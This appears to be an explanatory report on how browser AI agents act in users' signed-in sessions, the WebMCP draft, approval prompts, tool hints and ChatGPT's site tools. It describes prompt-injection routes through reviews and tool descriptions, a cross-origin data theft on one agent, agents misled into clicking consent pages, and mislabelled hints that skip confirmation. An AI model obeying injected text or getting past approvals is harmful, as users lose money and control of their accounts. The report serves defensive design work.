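# Reviewing, Approving and Turning Off AI Agents' Actions in a Signed-In Browser Session

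## How an AI agent acts inside a signed-in browser session

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a task on the web by opening pages, clicking, typing and submitting forms in a browser. A large language model picks the actions. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. Software turns the current page into text for the model, the model returns one or more actions, the software performs them, and the loop starts again with the resulting page. The user gives one instruction, in ordinary language, at the start.

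OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer agents that can act in a user's signed-in browser session, some as complete browsers and others as additions to an existing browser. Much of their usefulness comes from access to the user's accounts. An agent can reorder groceries or answer a message without a password because the user has already signed in to the shop and the mail service. The same access lets it spend the user's money on the wrong thing. The companies have therefore added software checks, requests for the user's approval, and settings that turn off the agent's abilities.

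### Why a website treats the agent as the user

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, does not by default connect one request to the one before, so websites use cookies to link them. When someone signs in to an online shop, the shop's server sends back a short string, which the browser stores and returns with later requests to that shop. *Cookies*, the current draft of the technical standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), gives the example of a session identifier called SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The server uses the string, which has no meaning of its own, as a key to look up its record of who signed in. The signed-in session lasts until the cookie expires or the server withdraws it, and during that time the server treats any request carrying the string as coming from the account holder.

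The browser attaches the cookie automatically, whether a person or a program clicked. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because the permission applies to any request the browser sends. Bingler and colleagues say the problem arises because the web address in a request identifies what to act on, while the cookie supplies the right to act on it, and the two can come from different parties.

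An agent working in that browser therefore needs no credentials of its own. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a set of Microsoft slides, assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser. Tests in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) support this assumption. In all seven AI browsers tested in early 2026, the agent could read pages as personalised for a signed-in user.

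Which signed-in sessions an agent can use depends on where it runs. An extension in the user's everyday browser can use the sessions already open there. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that runs on a remote computer with its own sessions. The user has to sign in again there, and that session may stay active for later tasks.

### Clicking through the shop or calling its functions

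Suppose a user who is signed in to an online shop tells the agent to find the cheapest decaf coffee and order two bags. Under interface control, the agent uses the page as a person would. It types in the search box, reads the results, opens a product, adds it to the cart, changes the quantity, goes to checkout and clicks "Place order". At each step, the model has to work out from the page what a button or field is for. Google (2026) describes this as the method's weakness in its introduction to WebMCP for developers, because there may be many steps and each leaves room for interpretation.

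Site tools are functions that a page offers to the agent, each with a name, a description and defined inputs. WebMCP, a draft browser interface, gives pages a standard way to offer them. If the shop offers `search_products`, `update_cart` and `place_order`, the agent can do the whole job in three calls, the last of them with the items, the total and the delivery address as inputs. Each function runs in the open page, so the shop's server receives the user's cookie just as it would after a click. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that such tools work with the user's signed-in session.

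A click on "Place order" doesn't include the price or address, so whoever checks it has to find them on the page. A function call can include its inputs, which makes it easier for a program to compare them with the user's request. But the shop chooses the function's name, so the name doesn't prove what the function does, and OpenAI warns that site tools may expose functions that the visible page does not have.

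### One order, from offer to record

Four parties can observe or interrupt the coffee order: the website, the browser, the agent's software and the user. (One company may make both the browser and the agent, as Google does with Gemini in Chrome.)

When the shop's page loads, a script registers the three tools with the browser. The shop's developers choose which functions to register, and leaving one out is the earliest way to keep an agent from calling it. Klepper (2026), in *How WebMCP fits in user journeys*, describes a party-supplies shop whose tools search the stock and fill a wish list, while the customer handles checkout. The developers can also mark `place_order` as consequential. Google (2026) recommends that tool builders do this for actions such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The browser can refuse to register a tool, as Chrome does by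 default for frames embedded from another origin. The user may see an indicator in the address bar, as in ChatGPT's desktop app, or may see nothing.

The agent's software has to open a page to find out whether the site offers any tools. It collects each tool's name, description and inputs and passes them to the model. At this point, the software can drop a tool or scan the descriptions for hidden instructions, and the browser can withhold the list. The user can only grant or refuse the agent access to the whole site at this stage. The site's owner may see only an ordinary page visit.

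Next the model proposes a `place_order` call that specifies two bags, $27 and the home address. At this point the call is only text inside the agent's software. The shop has not received it, the browser has nothing to run, and the user can read it only if the software displays it. This is the easiest point at which to stop the order. The earlier search and cart change went through the same sequence, probably without the agent asking the user.

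The next step is automated review. A program may apply a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted sites, or a second model may compare the call with what the user asked for. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google design in which the second model receives only a description of the proposed action and none of the page's raw text. Text on a hostile page therefore cannot reach the second model directly, but that model also has less context for judging the action. If the call is rejected, it goes back to the first model for another plan. The shop is not told about the rejection, and the user may not be either.

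When an action needs confirmation, the agent's software or the browser pauses and displays a prompt, and the user approves, refuses or takes over. A prompt that gives the item, the total and the address can expose a mistake that "Allow place_order?" would hide. The shop can also display its own dialog, but an agent can click a dialog that is part of a web page. In Hossen's test sites, the consent page was meant for the account holder to click, but agents misled by text on a different page clicked it instead.

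If the user agrees, the browser passes the call to the page's function, which sends a request to the server with the cookie attached. The shop can then refuse the order, cap the quantity or demand the password again. *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that when the tool is an ordinary web form, the page also receives a flag that an agent triggered the submission. The user watches the form fill in and still has to press the button, unless the developer has chosen automatic submission. With interface control, the page is not guaranteed to receive any sign that an agent was involved. The user can stop the agent's next actions, but once the server has accepted the order, undoing it depends on the shop's cancellation rules.

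The completed order leaves traces in several places. The shop has a record of the sale under the customer's name, which may not mention an agent, and the browser has its history. The agent's software may also keep a log of its steps. Chrome displays one as the agent works, and ChatGPT lists recently used tools. A log doesn't stop the agent by itself, but it may let the user cancel the order before the coffee ships. It can also help the developer catch an attack in progress. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get one right.

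### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An attacker could post a product review that reads like an instruction to the agent. If the agent follows it, the attack is a prompt injection, in which text in a page, message or tool result makes the agent follow someone other than its user. In its security advice for agent developers, Google (2026) describes two ways this can happen through site tools. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs, and an honest site can return them by accident when a tool's output includes something a stranger wrote, such as a comment.

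This happens because the user's request and the stranger's review reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

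An agent that obeys the review does its damage with the user's authority. Computer security has long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one with legitimate authority that someone else induces to misuse it. In the original case, which Hossen retells from the computer scientist Norm Hardy, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let its callers name the file for its output. When a caller named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used authority from one party on a target chosen by another, without checking that the authority was meant for that target.

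Cross-site request forgery is an older version of this problem. A hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a shop, and the browser adds the shop's cookie. Websites defend themselves by accepting only requests that come from their own forms, and browsers can withhold cookies from requests that start on another site. Neither defence does much against an agent, because the agent opens the shop's real page and submits its real form. Hossen points out that a check tying the request to the form therefore cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

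The confused deputy problem is also harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it has read. The chain of authority runs through people, companies and several pieces of software. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email, whereas the compiler received an explicit command. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends putting more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do and less into keeping bad text away from it.

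### Why the same-origin policy does not help much

Browsers already keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. If someone has a bank and a malicious site open in separate tabs, the malicious site's code cannot read or change the bank's page.

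An agent gets around this rule without breaking it by reading a page on one origin, keeping what it read in the model's working text, and then clicking or typing on another origin. The browser has nothing to block, because no page's code has crossed the boundary between origins. Designers cannot simply forbid agents from carrying information between origins, because many tasks depend on it. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

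Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that four of the agents they tested (ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet) read content from other origins embedded in the current page. On Atlas, they completed a theft of data across origins. For the other three, they established only that the preconditions for such a theft existed if a prompt injection succeeded. They argue that where an agent can read and act across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The tests date from January and February 2026, and the products have changed since, but this argument does not depend on any one version.

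Google advises agent builders to restrict the agent to origins relevant to the task. That would keep an instruction injected through a review on the coffee shop's site from making the agent act on the user's bank site. It would not protect the coffee order, because the review and the "Place order" button are on the same site.

### Failures with no attacker

Much can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith. Huang imagines a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`, which might display the cart for review or buy everything in it. A user who only wanted to look could end up with a purchase, and it is unclear whether the agent or the shop should answer for it. The classification in the slides of this as not really a security concern is fair, but the user who is charged is still harmed.

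The user's own request can be ambiguous. Klepper's fictional shopper asks for the best prices at two or three local stores and assumes, without saying so, that no item will be added to two carts and that "local" means Springfield. A program that compares the agent's calls with the request could approve a duplicate purchase because the request didn't rule one out. The shopper would probably notice the duplicate immediately in a confirmation that listed the items.

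An agent can also make mistakes when both the request and the tool are clear. Google's *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) gives examples such as filtering flights before searching for any, or trying to cancel an order that has already shipped. The website can catch these errors and send back an explanation that lets the agent recover. It cannot catch an error that results in a valid order, such as buying twenty bags of coffee instead of two or ordering from the wrong account. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to stop the task themselves if the agent opens the wrong account or page.

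### Review, approval and the off switch

Reviewing an action means checking it, then allowing or blocking it. A program can review every call without taking up the user's time, but it will sometimes be wrong. Gating an action means holding it until the user approves it, which adds human judgement but depends on the user reading the prompt. Disabling a capability prevents the action in advance, regardless of what the agent has read or how tired the user is, but it blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones.

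Products combine these, and one part can then depend on another in ways that are easy to miss. In Chrome, according to Parker, fixed rules and models determine when to ask the user for confirmation, as a guard against both attacks and the model's own mistakes. The user's approval therefore depends on the program that triggers the prompt. If that program fails to recognise a purchase, no prompt appears. Google's advice to agent builders, by contrast, leans towards assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or markings clearly indicate otherwise.

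ChatGPT's desktop app has a setting that turns off site tools, but OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may still be able to help through regular browsing when a tool is unavailable. With the setting off, the agent can't call `place_order`, but the "Place order" button is still on the page. Much the same is true if the shop withdraws its tools. The shop can also end the session, so that the server stops accepting the cookie and the agent loses access to the account, but the customer then has to sign in again.

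## How websites declare functions and request approval in WebMCP

The coffee shop's `place_order` tool starts as a short script in the shop's page. The script gives the browser the tool's name, description and input schema, along with the function to run. A version that follows the pattern in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration site, could look like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
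  name: "place_order",
  description: "Buy the product and charge the saved card.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      product:  { type: "string" },
      quantity: { type: "integer" },
      total:    { type: "number" },
      address:  { type: "string" }
    },
    required: ["product", "quantity", "total", "address"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: false, consequentialHint: true },
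  execute: async (input) => {
    return await shop.submitOrder(input);
  }
});
```

Here `shop.submitOrder` stands for the shop's existing code for sending an order to its server. The model receives the name, the description and the schema, but not the function. This gives it little information, since Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description and 150 for each input's. Software can use the schema to detect a call with no address, but not one that asks for the wrong number of bags.

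An agent fetches the list of tools with `getTools()` and runs one with `executeTool()`, as Shopify's *Web MCP tools* explains. Developers can also turn an ordinary HTML form into a tool by annotating it, but few have. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer and one of the proposal's main contacts, reported in August 2026 that pages in Chrome's trial had registered script-based tools about 172 million times and form-based tools about 20,000 times. (A page can register its tools every time it loads, so these figures don't measure how often agents used them.)

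### A draft on trial in two browsers

WebMCP comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Engineers from Microsoft and Google edit the draft specification, Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*. According to its status note, the draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one.

Chrome opened an origin trial of WebMCP on 9 June 2026, which lets websites try the unfinished feature on real visitors. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, published that August, lists a second trial in Microsoft's Edge and no support in Firefox or Safari. Details of the interface are still changing. An early draft attached `modelContext` to the browser's `navigator` object, but current code attaches it to `document`. Shopify warns that Chrome 153 rejects a tool's inputs unless the agent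 sends them as a string of JSON, a text format for data. It says Chrome plans to accept objects from version 155.

On 25 June 2026, the community group asked other W3C groups to review the draft, according to that day's minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). It was also moving the work to a working group, which can produce W3C standards. By 20 August, there was a draft threat model, but the privacy reviewers had not yet officially responded, according to that day's minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

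The most consequential of these reviews is by W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how new features affect the web as a whole. The review record, *Incubation* (2026), ends with an interim comment from 26 October. In it, TAG accepts that WebMCP addresses real problems with slow and brittle agents, and lists concerns to address before the feature ships. In November, an unofficial community guide, *WebMCP*, still described the proposal as a draft with trials in Chrome and Edge.

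### Why WebKit objects and Mozilla has not decided

WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, opposes the proposal. Explaining the Safari team's position, Mike Wyrzykowski argues mainly that if an agent has trouble using a page, the page's HTML is lacking. He says the remedy is to improve HTML and ARIA, the markup that screen readers rely on, which would benefit people, assistive technology and agents (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). He also disputes that tools are more reliable than pages, since the agent still has to interpret a name and a description that nobody can verify (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*). Search Engine Journal lists further objections, including privacy, security, portability and the choice of group to do the work.

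Farolino replied that Apple itself does something similar. Siri operates Mac apps through App Intents, functions that an app declares to the system, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility markup. Yoav Weiss, who works on deploying WebMCP to Shopify's stores, argued that no one could define HTML elements in advance for every tool developers need, such as searching a store's policies or showing one variant of a product.

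WebKit is right about verification, but HTML has the same problem, since a button marked "Continue" can also charge a card and better HTML would not prevent that. HTML's advantage for approval is that it gives the user a label to read. With WebMCP, as the TAG said in its interim comment, users might not know which tools a page offers unless they ask the agent. Marcos Caceres, a TAG member, also criticised a demonstration whose author had written limits on input values into the prompt text. An HTML form can state such limits as minimum and maximum values, which a browser checks.

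Mozilla's position was neutral in August, according to Search Engine Journal. In June, TAG members had said that Mozilla found the idea interesting and was watching what happened. Farolino wrote in August that Mozilla agreed agents need something beyond HTML and supported script-based tools in particular, though it had opinions on their design. By 9 October, Farolino was asking the TAG to wait for an updated Mozilla position while the two sides worked on changes to the interface. Farolino is an advocate of the proposal, so "neutral" is still the better description of Mozilla's position until Mozilla publishes something new.

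### Hints advise the agent, while the browser keeps sites apart

The `annotations` line in the example contains hints, and Chrome's guide for tool authors recommends three. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, such as a product search. `consequentialHint` marks one with significant or irreversible effects. `untrustedContentHint` marks one whose output may contain text from outsiders, such as customer reviews.

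A hint does not trigger any check by itself. The agent's software can read it and then run a stricter automated review, ask the user, or do neither. Sarah Drasner of Google acknowledged in a call with the TAG that a safeguard such as the read-only hint relies on the agent to act on it properly. In other parts of WebMCP, the browser can refuse an operation regardless of what the agent's developers have decided.

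| Mechanism | Purpose | What gives it effect |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Marks a tool that changes nothing | The agent's software, if it uses the hint |
| `consequentialHint` | Marks a tool with serious effects | The agent's software or the browser, if it uses the hint |
| `untrustedContentHint` | Marks output that may include outsiders' text | The agent's software, if it uses the hint |
| Origin isolation | Hides a page's tools from pages on other origins | The browser, by default |
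| `exposedTo` | Names other origins whose pages may use a tool | The browser |
| `tools` Permissions Policy | Controls which frames may register tools | The browser |

Suppose the coffee shop embeds a review widget from another company in a frame. The `tools` Permissions Policy, a rule about which parts of a page may use a browser feature, prevents the widget from registering its own tools unless the shop adds `allow="tools"` to the frame. Origin isolation prevents the widget's code from seeing or calling `place_order`. The shop could allow this access by listing the widget's origin in `exposedTo`, which also applies when the other company's page embeds the shop. Chrome for Developers advises that only origins the site trusts to act for its users should have access to a tool that changes things. A read-only tool, such as one that lists favourite products, can also reveal private information.

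An agent may also find tools from several frames at once, some with the same name. In May 2026 the community group therefore decided that `getTools()` should report where each tool came from. Software can then distinguish the shop's `place_order` from a lookalike in an embedded frame.

These limits all control which web pages can reach which tools. They don't stop the user's own agent from calling `place_order`, since sites register tools for agents to call, and they don't check what the function does. They also don't keep a prompt injection in the widget's reviews from reaching the model.

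### When the hint is wrong

A site can give a tool the wrong hint without intending to deceive anyone. For example, Huang's ambiguous `finalizeCart` tool might at first only display the cart, so its developer marks it read-only. If a colleague later adds one-click purchasing to the same function and forgets to update the hint, the tool can make a purchase while still labeled read-only.

A dishonest site can do the same on purpose. WebKit criticizes the specification by quoting its own acknowledgment that a tool's stated intent may not match what it does. An automated check may not catch the mismatch. If the user asked to see the cart and the agent proposes `show_cart`, a second model that compares the call with the request would probably approve it because the two match.

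The browser also can't confirm what a function does by watching it run, because it can see that the page sent a request but not what the shop's server did with it. Tom Jones, commenting in a W3C security group's tracker in November 2025, called for a separate layer that tests intent against results. Such a layer might expose a dishonest shop after the first bad order, but the first customer would still have to get the money back.

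Hints are still useful because the two possible mistakes differ greatly in the harm they do. A site that wrongly marks a search as consequential causes an unnecessary question, but if it wrongly marks a purchase as read-only and the agent skips the question as a result, the user loses money. Suppose a confirmation takes five cents' worth of the user's attention, an unwanted order costs $27, and the user would always catch the error if asked. Skipping the confirmation is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 540 tools labeled read-only would place such an order. For an unwanted transfer of $2,700, the threshold is one in 54,000.

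Honest shops may well be that reliable. But an attacker also gets to write hints, and has an obvious reason to write `readOnlyHint: true` on the most damaging tool. The label is therefore least informative where the user most needs it. By contrast, an attacker gains little from marking a harmful tool as consequential, so an agent loses little by taking that hint at face value. (It should not follow it without limit, since a site that marks everything as consequential could wear the user down with questions.)

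A hint can therefore reasonably add scrutiny, but it should not remove scrutiny without other evidence. Google's guidance is slightly less strict. By default, agent developers should assume that a tool changes something, but a site can exempt its own tool through the description or `readOnlyHint`. The agent-browser tool, which agents use to control a browser, is stricter. According to its documentation, a page's claim that a tool is read-only cannot bypass the confirmation policy of the software that runs the agent. Google's example browser extension always trusts the annotations, but Google built it to demonstrate how they change an agent's behaviour.

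`untrustedContentHint` also depends on the site's honesty. An honest coffee shop can use it to warn an agent that its reviews are untrusted, and the agent can then mark them off from its instructions before the model reads them. One method Google recommends is to encode the reviews in Base64, which makes the text about a third longer but prevents an attacker from faking the end of the marked-off passage. A malicious shop would leave the hint out, so Google's sample instructions for the model classify all WebMCP output as untrusted, with or without the hint.

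### Who should ask the user?

If hints can't be relied on, someone still has to decide when to ask the user for approval and who should ask. The community group has worked on this since 2025 in several numbered discussions (issues) in its public tracker.

Issue 44 concerns permission for particular actions, such as deleting something, rather than for a whole site. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025), the minutes of 11 December, records two difficulties. The first is double prompting. If the agent's software asks about the $27 coffee order and the shop then asks again, the user mostly learns to click through prompts. But if each relies on the other to ask, neither does. The second is that a website's own words could appear inside a browser prompt, which users have more reason to trust than a web page. A malicious shop could describe its purchase tool there as a harmless age check.

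Both the shop and the agent's software have weaknesses as the one to ask the user for approval. The shop knows what its function does, but it may be dishonest, and an agent can click a dialog in a web page. The agent's software has the user's request and can display a question outside the page, but it learns about the function mostly from the shop. Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require agents to obtain consent, though he noted that web standards don't usually dictate what a prompt looks like. James Garbutt, another participant, objected that software outside the browser could get around such a rule. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft agreed that there would always be some way around it, but thought a browser could still protect the great majority of people, who don't use such software. The meeting did not settle who should ask the user.

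Hofmann then raised issue 176, about which actions an agent should ask the user to approve. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of 14 May 2026, records the complaint that `readOnlyHint` only separates reading from writing. In the coffee order, `search_products` reads, while `update_cart` and `place_order` both write. An agent that asks before every write would also ask before updating the cart, although the user can quickly empty it. Hofmann argued that people explore software by trying things and undoing them, and that agents should be able to do the same.

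The group could not agree on the right word. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, but a calendar invitation to other people is harder to classify, because they have still seen it even if it is later deleted. Hofmann suggested a category for actions that other people would notice. Huang worried that developers would apply "consequential" too loosely. Farolino proposed that a tool should declare at registration whether it will need the user, and Huang replied that pushing developers towards user interaction would force a particular design on them. Hofmann also objected to relying on free text in the description. Hofmann thinks hints are for fixed rules in the agent's software, which could hide certain tools from the model when there is less reason to trust it.

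The meeting resolved only to collect use cases, but Chrome's guide for tool authors, last updated on 1 September, recommends `consequentialHint` and lists no hint for reversible actions. `consequentialHint` works well enough for the coffee order. But without a hint for reversibility, an agent has no standard way to learn that emptying a cart, sending a calendar invitation and deleting a draft differ in how easily the user can undo them.

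### From `requestUserInteraction` to `requestUserInput`

Hints leave the agent or browser to decide whether to ask the user. WebMCP also lets a site's own function pause partway through to involve the user, using what the draft called `requestUserInteraction`. In Walderman's example, an agent calls one tool to order a product, the user reviews the order on the shop's own checkout form, and the agent receives only the final result.

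This works if the user is looking at the page. Alex Nahas pointed out in issue 165 that the user may be elsewhere, for instance giving instructions from a desktop chat program while the browser runs on a remote server, and then nobody would see the page's form. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla wanted a guarantee that the user would always see such a request, but was concerned that a hostile site could bombard people with them.

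Walderman responded with pull request 204, a proposed change to the draft that replaces `requestUserInteraction` with `requestUserInput` and gives it three modes. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of 11 June, describes them:

- In "interactive" mode, the page displays its own interface and takes the user's answer, much as before.
- In "form" mode, the agent's software displays a form and passes the answer back to the tool.
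- In "url" mode, the agent's software sends the user to a web address, so that a password, for example, never passes through the agent.

Farolino had come to doubt the "form" mode because web pages already have forms and agents have their own ways of asking people for information. Walderman partly agreed and noted that the agent's software sees what the user types into the form even if the model never does. Both saw some value in the "url" mode for a user who is away from the browser, although Farolino pointed out that a browser doesn't always know that an agent is operating it. The group agreed to specify the "interactive" mode first and keep discussing the other two.

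That choice suits an ordinary browser, where the page and the user are in the same place. But as Walderman said at the meeting, "interactive" is a mode for browser users, while issue 165 had been about everyone else. The choice also lets the site word the question. A shop can use the question to protect customers from an agent's mistakes, but a dishonest shop can skip it or make it misleading, so an agent still needs its own confirmation.

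The change has been slow to reach developers. The group's 20 August meeting covered reviews, debugging and measurement. Chrome's 1 September guide still refers to `requestUserInteraction` and to an ongoing discussion about how the parties should manage consent. Later that month, Caceres told the TAG that the permission layer was still missing and that the people working on WebMCP knew it.

People disagree about whether that should hold up the whole proposal. Farolino told the TAG in August that agents already carry personal data between sites and misuse forms without WebMCP, so the remedy has to come from the agents rather than from an interface inside one page. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, accepted that those risks exist today but argued that building agents into the web platform should improve on the current situation. Farolino is right that no function in a shop's page can supervise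 everything an agent does across sites. But the unanswered part of issue 44 is only about how a shop, a browser and an agent divide responsibility for one question about one order, and a shared interface is a natural place to settle that.

### A hotel booking that waits for a button

Cloudflare's *WebMCP* documents a working example of a tool that pauses to wait for a person. The example uses Browser Run, a Cloudflare service that runs browsers on remote servers, and a demonstration site for a hotel chain, L'Atelier. The site's first page offers three tools: `lookup_amenity`, `search_location` and `view_hotel`. Searching for Paris loads the results page, where `filter_search_results` becomes available, and the example narrows the list to hotels with breakfast. After a hotel is chosen, booking takes two calls, first `start_booking` with no inputs and then `complete_booking` with a first name,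 last name and email address.

The tool then waits for someone to select "Confirm Reservation" in the browser before the booking goes through. Browser Run provides a live view of the remote page, so a user can do this from a different machine. This is one practical answer to Nahas's problem, but it depends on Cloudflare's product, not on the WebMCP draft.

The inputs to `complete_booking` include a name and an email address but not the hotel, dates or price, which the site keeps from earlier steps. A reviewer, human or software, therefore can't check the booking from the proposed call alone, and has to look at the page or reconstruct the booking from previous calls. A developer who wants agents to check purchases properly has a good reason to repeat such details in the inputs, as `place_order` does.

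The hotel's button is a reliable confirmation only if the agent's software prevents the agent from pressing it. In Hossen's tests, agents pressed the buttons on consent pages themselves.

### Shopify moves the final step

In August 2026, Shopify turned on ten WebMCP tools for every store built with Liquid, its theme language. An agent could search the catalogue, change the cart and call `proceed_to_checkout`, which checks that the cart isn't empty and takes the shopper to the checkout page. It does not complete the purchase. In the launch version, either the buyer had to do that on the checkout page or the agent had to click through the page using interface control.

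Shopify has since extended the tools past that boundary. When the shopper reaches an eligible checkout, the page registers a new set of tools. `get_checkout` reads the order, `update_checkout` can replace the contact details, delivery method, discount codes and payment, and `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* adds that the buyer handles some steps on the page, such as signing in to the payment service Shop Pay or answering a payment challenge. Shopify's overviews do not specify whether its own page or the agent's software asks the buyer to confirm the order, a question the W3C group left open in issue 44.

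Some protection comes from fixed rules. `update_cart` sets the cart to exactly the items the agent lists and removes everything else, so an agent working from an old copy could delete something the shopper had just added. To prevent this, Shopify's code compares versions first, and if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool changes nothing and returns the current cart. This check works without asking anyone, but it doesn't catch mistakes when the agent has read the right cart and misunderstood the request.

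Shopify also withholds the checkout tools in some situations, including business-to-business orders, checkouts inside mobile apps, and carts that contain another shop's merchandise. It tells agents to hand over to the buyer in those cases, and more generally not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls. The handover rule takes effect because the tools are absent, but the rule against operating the page's controls is advice that an agent able to click can ignore.

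### What a site owner can switch off

Developers who write a site's tools have the most control. They can leave a tool out, or register it and have a script withdraw it later, for example when the cart is empty. In general, a site can also disable a browser feature on its own pages through a Permissions Policy setting that its server sends with them. Site owners who get their tools from a platform have whatever switches the platform provides.

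On Hydrogen, Shopify's framework for custom storefronts, Shopify's WebMCP tools load by default, and a developer can turn them off by setting `webMcp` to `false`. For Liquid stores, Shopify announced at launch that there was nothing to install or configure, and its documentation describes no equivalent setting. The documentation also doesn't explain whether a merchant can disable one tool and keep the rest, or rewrite a description that misrepresents the shop. Search Engine Journal noted this gap in August, and Shopify's documentation still hadn't filled it in November. A merchant with a Liquid store therefore has no documented way to let agents search the catalogue but keep them out of the cart.

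Other companies leave the feature off by default. Vercel's *WebMCP* describes a storefront template that does this and advises developers to enable the feature only for active testing. Cloudflare's developer preview requires the site owner to opt in through a dashboard. Cloudflare then adds a script to the site's pages as it delivers them, and the script registers the packs of tools that the owner selected. The site gets tools without any change to its own code, but the people who wrote the tools have to decide whether to mark a purchase or a cancellation as consequential, and they may know little about what either involves on that particular site.

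## How ChatGPT reviews site tools and lets users turn them off

A shop's tools run only when an agent calls them. OpenAI gave ordinary users an agent that could call them when it added WebMCP support, called "site tools", to the built-in browser of its ChatGPT desktop app. Search Engine Journal dates the launch to 25 August 2026, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list it under 31 August. Two parts of the app can call site tools: ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks for the user, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

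### Which users, models and accounts

At launch, site tools worked only with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, not with GPT-5.6 Luna. Search Engine Journal reported that Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the versions for companies and educational institutions, didn't have them. For everyone else, access depended on a gradual rollout.

By the end of October, OpenAI had brought GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models to Work and Codex, but its release notes listed no further changes to site tools. On the feature's help page, OpenAI names no models and says only that the account, the selected model and the page must all support site tools. A user who sees no sign of the tools may therefore have trouble working out which of the three doesn't support them.

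It is also unclear how site tools apply to organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) did not announce them between late July and 26 October. OpenAI's guide for administrators, *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, now mentions them, but only to warn that permission to browse doesn't guarantee that site tools are available, and to advise administrators not to change their security requirements just because the option is missing.

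The ChatGPT app's built-in browser keeps its own cookies and sessions, so someone who is signed in to the coffee shop's site in Chrome may have to sign in again in the app. Until then, the agent sees only what a signed-out visitor would see. This limits the damage from a mistake, because the agent can reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to there.

The separation is weaker than it used to be. OpenAI's earlier guide, *In-app browser*, recommended the browser for pages that Codex could open without logging in. The current version supports sign-in, autofill and password management. OpenAI also gives administrators a setting to block the import of cookies, passwords and history from another browser, which implies that users can otherwise import them. Cookies can carry a signed-in session, so a user who imports everything may give the agent access to many accounts that it couldn't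 reach from a fresh browser.

A user who wants the agent to work in existing Chrome sessions can install OpenAI's browser extension instead, but site tools don't work there. The extension usually gives the agent access to more accounts than the built-in browser does, but the agent can act on them only through each site's interface.

### The website-access prompt

ChatGPT prompts the user for permission before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a more permissive setting. OpenAI says users of the Chrome extension can allow the website for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. Users of the built-in browser can change their earlier decisions in Settings > Browser, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

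This is a site permission. The prompt names a host, such as `example.com`, so one "yes" can cover both a shop's product pages and the account page with the saved card. The user usually gives permission at the start of a task, before anyone knows which tools the agent will call. A user who chose "always allow" won't be asked again, even months later.

Administrators can narrow these permissions. They can limit an ordinary website approval to one turn, meaning the agent's work on a single message, or to one conversation. They can also stop members from saving permanent approvals, and set separate rules for uploading and downloading files. If an administrator has blocked a website, a member's approval doesn't unblock it.

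A program may also answer some approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* describes a setting called "Approve for me", which passes eligible requests to a separate automated reviewer. If the reviewer approves, the agent continues without asking the user. If it refuses, the agent may try a safer approach or ask the user. The setting can apply to browser actions. OpenAI doesn't list which ones are eligible, but says the reviewer doesn't replace every prompt.

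### The list behind the arrow

When a page offers tools, an arrow appears in the address bar. It is gray while the tools are available and blue while ChatGPT is using them. Clicking the arrow opens a list that shows whether each tool can read information or make changes. Selecting a tool shows an explanation of what it does.

This is more than most interfaces offer, and it partly addresses the W3C reviewers' complaint that users might have to ask the agent which tools a page has. But OpenAI doesn't document how it decides whether a tool reads data or makes changes. Since WebMCP's descriptions and hints come from the website, it's safest to treat the list as the website's description of its tools.

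ChatGPT can find a tool that matches the request and call it automatically, even if the user hasn't opened the list.

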